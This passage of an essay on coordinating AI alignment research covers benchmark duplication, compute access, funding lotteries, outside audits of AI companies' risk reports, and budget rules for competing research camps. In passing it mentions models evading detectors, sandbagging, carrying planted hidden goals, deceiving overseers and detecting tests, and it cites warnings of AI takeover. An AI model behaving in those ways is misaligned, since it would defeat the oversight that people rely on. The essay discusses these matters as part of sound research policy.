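Kuhn's defence works well for Task Reliability. A team that commits to a bad training method will see its models fail at ordinary tasks and can then try something else. The defence works less well for Takeover Avoidance, because it depends on researchers seeing surprising results, and a model that had learned to evade a detector would not show them any.

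## What uncoordinated research costs

When nobody directs a field, nobody can commit all of it to one bad approach, but the field is fragmented, and research groups do not share priorities, measures or results. Two groups may do the same work without knowing it, or report results that cannot be compared. A group may be too small to afford the computing power it needs. Some problems may be neglected because they suit none of the groups.

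A director could reduce all four costs, but some of them would also fall without one.

### Duplicated work

Nobody seems to have measured how much alignment research repeats other alignment research. The best indirect evidence comes from benchmarks. *AISafetyBenchExplorer* (Solanke, 2026) catalogued 195 AI safety benchmarks from 2018 to 2026, including 57 from 2023, and classed only seven as popular. The public code for 137 of the 195 had gone stale. Researchers apparently prefer building new benchmarks to maintaining old ones.

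Li, Fung and colleagues (2026) examined 40 benchmarks in *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* and concluded that their makers had worked largely independently, covering some of the same risks and leaving gaps elsewhere. The number of benchmarks alone would not show this overlap, because benchmarks can test different things. Researchers have also reviewed the benchmarks repeatedly. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 of them in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, published in January, Solanke's review followed in April, and Li and colleagues published theirs in May. The three reviews had different purposes, but the researchers must have read many of the same papers.

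Some repetition is useful. Claims about drugs and genes held up better when independent teams had made them, and alignment has too few independent checks. Testing another team's result adds evidence even if the finding is the same, but building a tool without knowing that an identical one exists adds very little. A director who wanted to cut duplication would have to tell these cases apart, and might well cut the replications first because they look the most repetitive.

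### Results that nobody can compare

Li and colleagues also tested twelve AI models on four of the benchmarks and ranked the models on each. On a scale from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (identical rankings), the four rankings scored 0.10. Unrelated rankings would agree at least that well 94 per cent of the time. A company could therefore make its model look safer just by choosing a favourable benchmark.

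However, the four benchmarks covered three different risks. An agent may carry out a user's harmful request, obey malicious instructions hidden in an email or web page, or break rules to reach a target. A model that resists one of these may be bad at resisting another, so some of the disagreement between the benchmarks comes from the models rather than from faults in the tests.

Solanke's examples are harder to excuse. Three benchmarks each report a "safety score", but one measures whether a model leaks forbidden information, another how safe its answers are for a particular user, and the third how well it handles medical requests. A high refusal rate is good on a benchmark of harmful requests and bad on one of harmless requests. Someone who read only the headline figures could easily draw the wrong conclusion. Solanke has not yet counted how many of the catalogue's measures clash like this.

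Researchers can fix much of this by agreeing on definitions. The EvalEval Coalition, a group of 400 members, has built a data standard for comparing results across models and laboratories, and CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, has adopted it. Founders Pledge, a charity that helps entrepreneurs give money away, granted the coalition $63,000 to put such results on a public dashboard. The grant was very small for this field and did not require anyone to direct the research centrally.

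A data standard does not determine what a test should measure, though. Two groups may use different measures because one wants to prevent an AI takeover and the other wants to protect teenagers from harmful chatbots. To put their results on one scale, a director would have to decide how much each goal matters.

### Teams without computing power

According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a leading AI model costs hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, and the cost has grown by a factor of about 3.5 each year since 2020. Independent researchers cannot afford to repeat that work to check it. The leading companies also have stronger models than the ones they release, so outsiders may be studying problems that the companies' staff no longer work on.

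Even a generous grant does not close the gap. Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — Compute Resources for AI Safety Research* (2025) records $2.6 million over three years for Jacob Steinhardt's laboratory to buy computing power. That is a lot for a university group, but only about 1 per cent of the cost of developing a $250 million model. OpenAI says that independent researchers often find it difficult to do alignment work that requires leading models and a great deal of computing power. The company has an interest in seeming indispensable, but the international report makes the same point.

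Funders have begun to respond by making some groups much larger. Resolution, a new alignment organisation, has a $160 million grant from Coefficient Giving, of which $52 million depends on how well it hires and how much computing power it needs. The total is more than 250 times the average grant from the UK's Alignment Project. Resolution hopes to put rigorous alignment research on a more even footing with AI companies. The money can pay for computing power, but not for access to models that companies keep to themselves.

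Central authority could reduce this problem more directly than the others. A government could require companies to give outsiders access, as Hammond proposed, and researchers could use it whatever their conception of alignment. But computing time would be too limited for everyone, so somebody would still have to decide whose experiments ran first.

### Problems without an owner

A problem can go unsolved because nobody has an incentive to solve it. Companies cannot sell the solution, academics cannot easily publish it, and a funder who waits for applications never hears about the problem. Coefficient Giving's *Project Tailwind*, a call for founders that opened in September 2026, seeks people to work on "critical, unsolved problems that no one owns." *About Project Tailwind* compares AI with other industries that can cause serious harm. Aviation has incident investigators, medicine has disease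 surveillance, and finance has independent auditors, but until recently AI had nothing similar.

Coefficient Giving is offering $200,000 to $2 million to develop an idea over 9 to 18 months, up to $20 million to launch an organisation, and from $20 million to more than $200 million to set up or expand a large one. It also pays a bounty for referring successful founders. It reports that, 12 days after first speaking with the founder Jacob Tsimerman, it approved $10 million towards his institute, which will encourage leading mathematicians to work on AI safety. By creating organisations to fill the gaps it sees, Coefficient does part of a director's job, though it can't give anyone orders.

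The call is weaker evidence that the gaps exist, because it is an advertisement. *Build something important*, Coefficient Giving's list of ideas, says that including a problem means the funder wants to pay for more work on it, not that nobody is working on it. The list also covers only catastrophic risks, so someone with a different conception of alignment would find other problems that nobody is working on.

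Even people who worry about the same risk may disagree about how many researchers are working on it. The essay *PSA* argues that almost nobody is working directly on aligning superintelligence, although many people assume that a large part of the AI safety community is. It concedes that which work counts is debatable. One critic also respected the more fundamental research but thought it would be a huge mistake to conclude that incremental progress does not help.

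New organisations could also make the other costs worse. Twenty founders might take on twenty neglected problems, but they would also create twenty small teams that need computing power and choose their own measures. Coefficient Giving seems to recognise this, since its *Frequently Asked Questions* tells prospective founders that joining an existing group is sometimes better. It also warns them that experts in the field disagree on fundamental assumptions.

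### Safety and ethics researchers

In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller measured one large division, between AI safety and AI ethics. They used keywords and a language model to find the 6,442 papers on either subject among 102,329 from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025. They labelled each paper safety, ethics or mixed by the keywords it matched, and labelled its authors the same way. They then drew a network of the 4,564 people who had written at least two of the papers, linking co-authors.

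A study of co-authorship among AI safety and AI ethics specialists found that the two sides seldom work together. Of the links between specialists, 83.1 per cent joined two safety researchers or two ethics researchers, compared with about 50 per cent if specialists had chosen their co-authors at random. The study did not examine citations, so it does not show whether the two sides read each other's work.

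But the 83.1 per cent figure matches the study's separate figures for safety and ethics only if the calculation excludes people with a mixed label, who make up 51 per cent of the network. Writing one paper that mentions misinformation and another that mentions interpretability would be enough to get that label. Still, half the regular authors have touched on both subjects, so the field is not quite as divided as the headline figure suggests.

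Roytburg and Miller also argue that a few people hold the two communities together. They traced the shortest chain of co-authors between each safety specialist and each ethics specialist, and found that 58.0 per cent of these chains ran through the best-connected 1 per cent of authors, around 46 people. When they shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random, 52.9 per cent of the chains still ran through the same people. Most of the concentration therefore comes from a few people writing with a great many others, and would exist even without a division between safety and ethics.

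The distances show a similar pattern. Chains of five links or fewer connected 16.9 per cent of pairs with one safety and one ethics specialist, compared with 21.5 per cent when labels were assigned at random. But such chains connected only 15.0 per cent of pairs of ethics specialists, so ethics specialists were slightly easier to reach from the safety side than from within ethics. At seven links, the separation was no longer statistically significant.

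The division is real, but many people already work across it. Roytburg and Miller suggest that tools for inspecting neural networks could help ethics researchers audit systems for bias, and that ethics researchers' methods for consulting the public could help decide which values to give an AI. Funders could pay for such joint projects without asking participants to agree on which problem matters more.

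### Whether researchers add up

All this assumes that researchers would achieve more if somebody brought them together. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute doubted this in 2023, arguing that alignment researchers do not "stack", meaning that a team four times as large does not finish in about a quarter of the time. In his view, a skilled newcomer with their own vision sets off in a new direction and does not make anyone already in the field much faster. Assistants might double the speed of one such person. Soares had tried several times to get people capable of leading research to lead it in the same direction, and had failed.

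He did not think anyone was doing anything wrong, since new sciences often grow this way, but he worried about how long it would take. If every vision would succeed, but only after 30 years of work, then adding people with new visions would never produce a solution sooner than 30 years after work on the first vision began.

One reader replied that nobody knows in advance how long a vision will take. If each vision takes a random time averaging 30 years, with the same chance of success in each year of work until it succeeds, the first success among n visions takes an average of 30/n years. Ten people working on separate visions would wait three years on average, the same as if they had all worked on one vision and their efforts had added up perfectly.

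This reply assumes that someone who has worked for a decade is no closer to success than someone who started yesterday. If every vision instead needs at least ten years of work, followed by a random wait averaging 20 years, ten people would need 12 years on average for one of them to succeed, and even a hundred would need slightly over ten. Soares's point still holds in a weaker form, since adding people shortens the random wait but not the minimum period of work.

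Both calculations also assume that success with any one vision would be enough. If three visions each solved a different part of the problem and people needed all three, the average wait under the reader's assumptions would be 30 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3), or 55 years.

Another reader mostly blamed the nature of the problem but thought the community's culture made matters worse. Its online forums reward people for inventing their own concepts, while academic journals tend to reject work that only reinvents someone else's. A third pointed out that good researchers are not usually good managers, so a few failed attempts to build a team prove little. Failed visions may still help, because later researchers can see what others have tried.

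If Soares is right, a director could hire every visionary in the field and they would still pursue the same separate programmes. Groves's physicists could divide up a calculation because they shared a theory of what they were calculating. A director might help the visionaries by buying them computers, but that would not get them to work together.

Resolution may test Soares's argument. It brings together researchers from the UK AI Security Institute's alignment team, which ran the Alignment Project, and from Timaeus, a group that applies a mathematical theory of learning to alignment. It aims to have 40 to 80 staff within two years and is investing heavily in automated research. If the two groups prove things together that neither was likely to prove alone, Soares was too pessimistic. AI agents could also weaken his argument, because an agent that can run a thousand experiments may speed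 up a visionary by much more than a factor of two.

### The argument from time

The strongest reason to appoint a director before experts agree is that there may not be time to wait. *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) reports that Paul Christiano told an audience in Toronto that November that there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years." By his definition, quoted in *Driverless* (Wells, 2026), a takeover would put AI systems with goals of their own in charge, and a person who wanted to stop them would have as little chance as one trying to stop the US military. In an interview a few days later, Christiano put the risk for the next year alone nearer 10 per cent than 1 per cent (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*).

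If Christiano is right, a field that argues about its goal for two years, as the uranium committee in effect did, may not have a third year. But that urgency also makes a director's wrong choice more harmful, because there may be no time to correct it.

Suppose the risk of takeover is 10 per cent a year until researchers have a method that prevents it. Scattered groups would take two years to find one. A director who concentrates everyone on a single approach would take one year if the approach is right and three if it is wrong. The total risk is then 19 per cent with scattered groups, 10 per cent with a director who chooses well, and 27 per cent with one who chooses badly. On average, a director lowers the risk if the chance of choosing well is above 47 per cent.

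With a risk of 1 per cent a year, the three totals would be about 2, 1 and 3 per cent, and the director would need a 50 per cent chance of choosing well. A tenfold increase in the annual risk therefore makes both the gain from a good choice and the loss from a bad one eight or nine times larger, but hardly changes how likely the director must be to choose well. Urgency is a strong reason to care about who chooses and how, but by itself only a slight reason to have one person choose.

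In Patel's summary, Christiano thinks no current approach has better than even odds of letting people control superintelligence. This is a bigger problem for a director who wants to bet on a single approach than for one who runs several at once, as Groves did with uranium and plutonium.

Christiano proposes that AI companies pause progress on their algorithms until they can protect their models and research secrets from theft. A pause would give uncoordinated researchers more time to work and a central director more time to notice a mistake.

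Someone who finds takeover implausible will not accept any of these numbers. People who care about Social Judiciousness may feel just as much urgency about harm that AI is already doing. A government that appointed a director because takeover might be three years away would therefore already have chosen preventing takeover as the goal.

### Bernal and Polanyi

British scientists had a version of this argument before AI research began. In *The Social Function of Science* (1939), the crystallographer J. D. Bernal complained that science was short of money, badly organised and too often devoted to profit or war. Bernal, a Marxist who admired Soviet science, wanted society to plan research around human needs. He thought scientists should help write the plans and that the plans should be flexible.

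The chemist Michael Polanyi helped to found the Society for Freedom in Science to oppose the central planning of research, and made his best-known argument against it in "The Republic of Science" (1962). He imagined a group of people trying to finish a huge jigsaw puzzle as fast as possible. They would do best to work at the same table, where each could watch what the others did and look for the next piece that fitted. If each took a share of the pieces away to work on alone, they would get nowhere, and if they all waited for a leader's instructions, the group would be hardly faster than the leader. Polanyi thought that scientists coordinate like the people at the table when they read each other's results and choose their next problem accordingly, which he called mutual adjustment.

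Polanyi also doubted that planners could foresee which research would be useful. He recalled that early in 1945 he and the philosopher Bertrand Russell were asked on the radio what practical use the theory of relativity might have, and neither could think of one. The atomic bomb exploded a few months later. A planner could answer that many of the people then building the bomb in New Mexico could have named a use.

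The jigsaw works because every player can tell when a piece fits. If some players think they are making a picture of a ship and others a picture of a forest, each group can still adjust to its own members. But when a forest player puts down a green piece, the ship players learn nothing useful from it and may want to remove it. Similarly, a researcher who fears AI takeover may learn nothing useful from a more accurate language model and may want it withdrawn.

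Polanyi thought that overlaps between scientists' areas of expertise kept standards roughly equal across all of science. An astronomer cannot assess medical research, but each scientist can assess work close to their own, and these overlapping areas form a chain between distant fields. The many people in Roytburg and Miller's network who have worked on both safety and ethics might form such a chain. They could spread standards of competence, since both sides can agree that a sample was too small or a proof was wrong. It is less clear that they could spread a view about which goal deserves more funding, since two people can write a good paper together and still disagree completely about that.

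The dispute weakens Bernal's position at least as much. "Human needs" is at least as vague as "alignment", and a planner has to decide what it means before ranking anything, whereas Polanyi's puzzle players can start without deciding. Without agreement, the players would probably leave two half-finished pictures and some pieces that nobody had tried to place. A planner might get them to finish one picture sooner, though it might be the wrong one.

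Polanyi's account of how scientists coordinate without central direction also requires that they can see each other's work. In alignment, a few companies keep their strongest models to themselves, so outside researchers can't adjust their own work to what is learned from those models.

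## Rules for directing research while the goal stays disputed

Researchers who disagree about what alignment means might still accept common rules for spending money, even if they reject each other's priorities. A director who enforced such rules would have less power than Groves had over the Manhattan Project, but would also need less agreement among researchers.

### A separate budget for each conception

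The simplest rule is to give each conception of the goal its own budget and success criterion. Reliability researchers then compete with each other on tests of reliability, and nobody has to decide whether a better chatbot is worth more than a study of lonely teenagers. This guards against a director who adopts one conception without noticing, and against reviewers who move money to whichever research produces results fastest.

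Congress has long funded the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) through separate sums for fields such as cancer, mental health and ageing, so a cancer researcher need not prove that cancer matters more than depression. But this gave patients' groups and scientists a reason to lobby for an institute of their own, and by 2006, when Congress capped the number, the NIH had 27 institutes and centres. Alignment camps would have the same reason to split if each camp had its own budget.

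Separate budgets also don't prevent one camp's research from harming another's. If a reliability team makes models better at deceiving their overseers, that sets back the takeover camp no matter who paid for the work. One remedy is to require the team to pay from its own budget for a test of whether its models have also become better at sandbagging. Jha and colleagues proposed similar experiments, though not as a condition of funding.

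### Reviews that more than one camp accepts

A failed project could survive for years if only its supporters judged it. The funder can therefore set a review date at the start and ask each team to write down which results would count against its project. At the review, the director may cut the project only on evidence that more than one camp accepts.

The camps that agree to close a project have to include the team's own. Otherwise the reliability and social camps could agree to close a project on AI takeover that neither liked. The team's camp should also keep the money saved, since nobody will admit a failure if rivals get it. And a camp should be free to drop its own work at any time, as ARIA did within a few conversations once Dalrymple had lost faith in part of his plan.

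Neuroscientists have tried something similar with two theories of consciousness, one of them championed by Stanislas Dehaene. Supporters of both theories agreed in advance on what each predicted, and other researchers then tested 256 people. The results, which the Cogitate Consortium published in Nature in 2025, contradicted some predictions of each theory, but neither side gave up its theory. Both sides took the data seriously, but they still disagreed about how much a failed prediction mattered.

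Shared evidence may be even scarcer on AI risk. In a project that the Forecasting Research Institute described in 2024, people who were worried about AI and sceptics spent weeks examining why they disagreed. Neither group's median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 changed much. At the end, it was about 20 per cent for the worried group and about 0.1 per cent for the sceptics.

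If the camps never accept the same evidence, the director can never cut anything, and old projects will take up the whole budget. Every grant therefore also needs an end date, after which the team must reapply to its own camp.

### Money for dissenters, and lotteries

Each camp will have its own orthodoxy, and some researchers will not belong to any camp. A funder can reserve part of its budget for them, ask reviewers only whether a proposal is competent, and draw lots among those that pass. Avin's simulations suggested that random choice explores unfamiliar research better than peer review does, and several funders have awarded grants this way.

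The Health Research Council of New Zealand has used a lottery since 2013 to award its Explorer Grants, worth NZ$150,000 each. Assessors judge whether each idea is viable and could transform its field, and the grants are drawn at random from those that pass. Liu and colleagues (2020) surveyed applicants and received 126 replies. Sixty-three per cent found a lottery acceptable for Explorer Grants, but only 40 per cent found it acceptable for other grants, and winners liked it more than losers did. Most said the lottery hadn't changed how long they spent on their applications, which weakens the common argument that lotteries save researchers' time.

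Other funders use chance more sparingly. From 2017 Germany's Volkswagen Foundation let a jury pick its favourites in one programme, then drew further winners by lot from the other proposals the jury thought good enough. The Swiss National Science Foundation draws lots only among proposals near the funding line that reviewers' scores cannot separate. The British Academy began trialling a lottery for its small grants in 2022, and reported that more people applied and that the money went to a wider range of ethnic groups and institutions. Because the applicants changed along with the method, it is hard to say how much of this the lottery caused.

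These results concern who applies, who wins and what they think of the lottery, so they don't show that lottery winners do better research. Studies of peer review offer some indirect evidence. In 2015 Danielle Li and Leila Agha examined more than 130,000 NIH grants and found that those scored one standard deviation worse had 15 per cent fewer citations. A year later Ferric Fang, Anthony Bowen and Arturo Casadevall reanalysed the better-scoring grants and found that scores predicted productivity poorly among them. So it seems reasonable to have reviewers reject weak proposals and then draw lots among the good ones.

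A quality bar can defeat the purpose of a funding lottery. In the UK's Alignment Project, a lottery at the final stage would have chosen only among proposals that the sponsors had already approved. A dissenter who wins also needs more than one small grant, and the next application may go to the reviewers the lottery was meant to bypass.

### Judges who do not answer to the director

Markram sat on the boards that advised him, and a director who judges his own programme has an obvious reason to think it is going well. AI companies have recently begun to let outsiders check their safety claims. These outsiders assess the risk from a company's models, not its choice of research, but they are the closest thing the field has to independent judges.

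Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argued that the company's models were unlikely to have strong covert capabilities and very unlikely to have severe hidden misalignment throughout their behaviour, and that safeguards would probably limit the harm from known misalignment. The company rated the risk from misalignment as low. Its previous rating was "very low", according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

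Three METR staff checked this argument in October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). They agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and they gave less credit to safeguards and alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

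The reasons for the verdict matter more to a research director than the verdict itself. A director who believed that alignment training had made the models safe would fund more of it, while one who accepted METR's explanation would expect the risk to grow with each more capable model and would want to find out quickly whether the training worked at all.

In May, METR (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from models automating research was very low, but found the company's evidence inadequate. For example, Anthropic had counted a missing survey answer as a "no". METR agreed only because of later evidence, including its own tests. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again accepted that the risk had been low, but added that the models had plausibly crossed an early-warning threshold. An outsider can't easily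 tell whether the risk really was low each time or the reviewers were reluctant to contradict the company hosting them.

That depends partly on the terms of access. For the October review, METR saw only Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, although it removed nothing. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced better terms for later work. Six METR staff now have access similar to an employee's. Anthropic cannot veto what they publish, but it can require redactions in narrow categories set beforehand, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks those redactions were justified.

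Even so, readers may have to take much on trust. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), saying that the evidence could help competitors. METR was free to disclose the redactions and give its main conclusions. But it said that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and readers cannot choose between them. METR also acknowledged that it had left some unflattering claims out of an earlier study of four companies, the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, and had avoided comparing the companies.

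OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also promised outsiders employee-level access, but the pilot that followed appeared much more restrictive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says six of its staff will spend four months investigating whether models try to subvert the methods used to control them. Apollo's staff may publish what OpenAI employees tell them only if OpenAI formally confirms it or they can establish it independently. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that they can disclose when OpenAI refuses to confirm something.

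Transluce has only six weeks for its assessment pilot with OpenAI. Under the terms in its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, OpenAI approves the staff, decides whether to grant further access and may request redactions. Transluce takes no payment and controls the report, but it cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, which may be the most important ones. The complete findings will go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

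Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a building with some of those employees. Gyges thinks an accountant in that position would probably have to withdraw from an audit, and adds that METR has too few staff and no authority that Anthropic cannot revoke. The point about authority is the hardest to answer, because Anthropic compares its arrangement to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, and a bank cannot remove its examiner.

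A government could appoint judges whom the director cannot dismiss. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) considers what should happen if the United States took direct control of developing human-level AI, without recommending that it do so. The project's leaders would continuously assess how hard alignment is. They would judge it harder if models kept deceiving people or finding ways to score well without doing the task, and easier if remedies for these problems kept working as models grew. If the leaders found they were not on track, they could stop before building something they couldn't control.

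The proposal would give a board of technical experts legal power over the project. Before each major step, such as training a model or using it internally, researchers would have to convince a supermajority of the board that going ahead was safe. A separate team would estimate the risks, so that the people managing them would not be judging their own work. Employees who disagreed could appeal to a panel outside their chain of command, as they can at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and could do so anonymously through a representative. Each research agenda would have its own team, at least until one agenda looked much better than the others.

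This would protect dissenters better than anything the companies have offered. It would not settle how to interpret signs of progress, because the most pessimistic researchers think that success on weaker models is no evidence about stronger ones. A board of technical experts also would not necessarily know much about harm to society. The company assessors have a similar limitation, since they mostly look for deception, sabotage and weak monitoring. A programme with three conceptions of alignment would need judges who understood all three.

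### Computing power for everyone

A central body could also provide what every camp needs, such as computers, access to models and teams that repeat experiments, and let others choose what to research. This would help small groups and make results easier to check. It works best for things that people can share without using them up. For example, letting one more researcher study a model takes up some computing time and poses a security risk, but otherwise leaves other researchers with nearly as much as before.

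The Foresight Institute, a nonprofit that funds research on emerging technologies, provides a small example of central direction. Its *AI for Science & Safety Nodes* offers researchers workspace and computing power at hubs in San Francisco and Berlin, along with grants that typically run from $30,000 to $100,000. The institute says it wants to counter the centralisation of computing power, talent and decisions, but its own staff screen the proposals first. They favour projects that use AI as the main tool, reduce existential risk and can show results within one to three years. A ten-year study of how chatbots change a town would do badly on all three criteria.

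When people want more computing power than there is, any way of sharing it ranks their projects. Suppose a centre can run 100 jobs a month and 25 teams want to use it. An equal split gives each team four jobs, which is plenty for a team that tests chatbots with a few standard questions. But a team that needs to run 20 jobs at once to train models with planted hidden goals cannot start. The centre has in effect ranked that project last without assessing its proposal.

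The centre can still avoid ranking the goals. It could give each camp the same number of computing credits and let the camps trade them, so that each decides how much its own large experiments are worth. The credits should be in addition to the camps' research money, because if the centre sold computing time, the camp with the richest donors could buy most of it. Replication needs a similar rule, since nobody can repeat every experiment. Each camp could choose a few of its rivals' results to check, so checking would focus on the results that people most doubt.

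### A budget of 100 units

Suppose a funder has 100 units to spend over four years, with a review after two. The amounts below are invented to show how the rules would fit together.

| Purpose | Units | What the rules settle | What somebody must still decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three conceptions, 20 each | 60 | Each camp ranks its own projects | Which conceptions get a budget, and how large |
| Dissenting proposals | 12 | A lottery picks among competent proposals | What counts as competent |
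| Computing power | 16 | Each camp and the dissenters get 4 units of credits | Which experiments are too dangerous to run |
| Replication | 4 | Camps choose which rival results to check | Whether a repeated experiment has confirmed the original |
| Outside judges | 8 | Judges publish without the director's approval | Who appoints and dismisses them |

With grants of half a unit, the dissenters' fund can support 24 projects. If 120 people apply and 48 proposals pass, each passing proposal has a 50% chance of being funded. A proposal should pass if a reader from any one camp thinks it competent, because requiring all three camps to approve would remove most of the dissent.

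The camps can also trade. If the social camp needs little computing power, it can sell two units of computing credits to the takeover camp for two units of money. The social camp then has 22 units of money for research, while the takeover camp has 18 and 50% more computing power than before. Both camps prefer this arrangement, and it requires no central ranking.

Suppose that, at the review, both the reliability and takeover camps accept that one reliability project has failed the test its team set. The director closes it and moves its five unspent units to other reliability work. Suppose also that a detector funded from the takeover budget has found hidden goals in 18 of the 20 models where researchers planted them. Half the takeover camp calls this a success, and the other half says that planted goals are too easy to find. The director has no agreed reason to cut the detector project, so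 the project keeps its money until the grant ends.

None of these rules can justify the three equal shares. If the takeover researchers said that controlling badly motivated AI and giving AI good motives were two separate conceptions of the goal, a division into four equal shares would raise their total from 20 units to 30 and cut the other two camps to 15 each. Someone has to rule on that claim, and the camps have too much at stake to do it themselves. A legislature or another public body would have more right to decide, even if it knew less about the research.

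Dangerous projects also need a different rule from failed ones. Suppose a reliability project succeeds, but its model has become much better at recognising when people are testing it. The takeover camp wants to stop the project and the reliability camp does not, so under the review rule it continues. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests letting even junior staff halt a training run at once, with longer pauses requiring approval from more senior people. Similarly, any camp could suspend another's experiment for a month, perhaps no more than twice a year to keep it from obstructing its rivals. The outside judges could extend the suspension, but they would have to weigh the benefit one camp expects against the danger another fears. That would bring back the dispute about the goal, though only for one experiment at a time.
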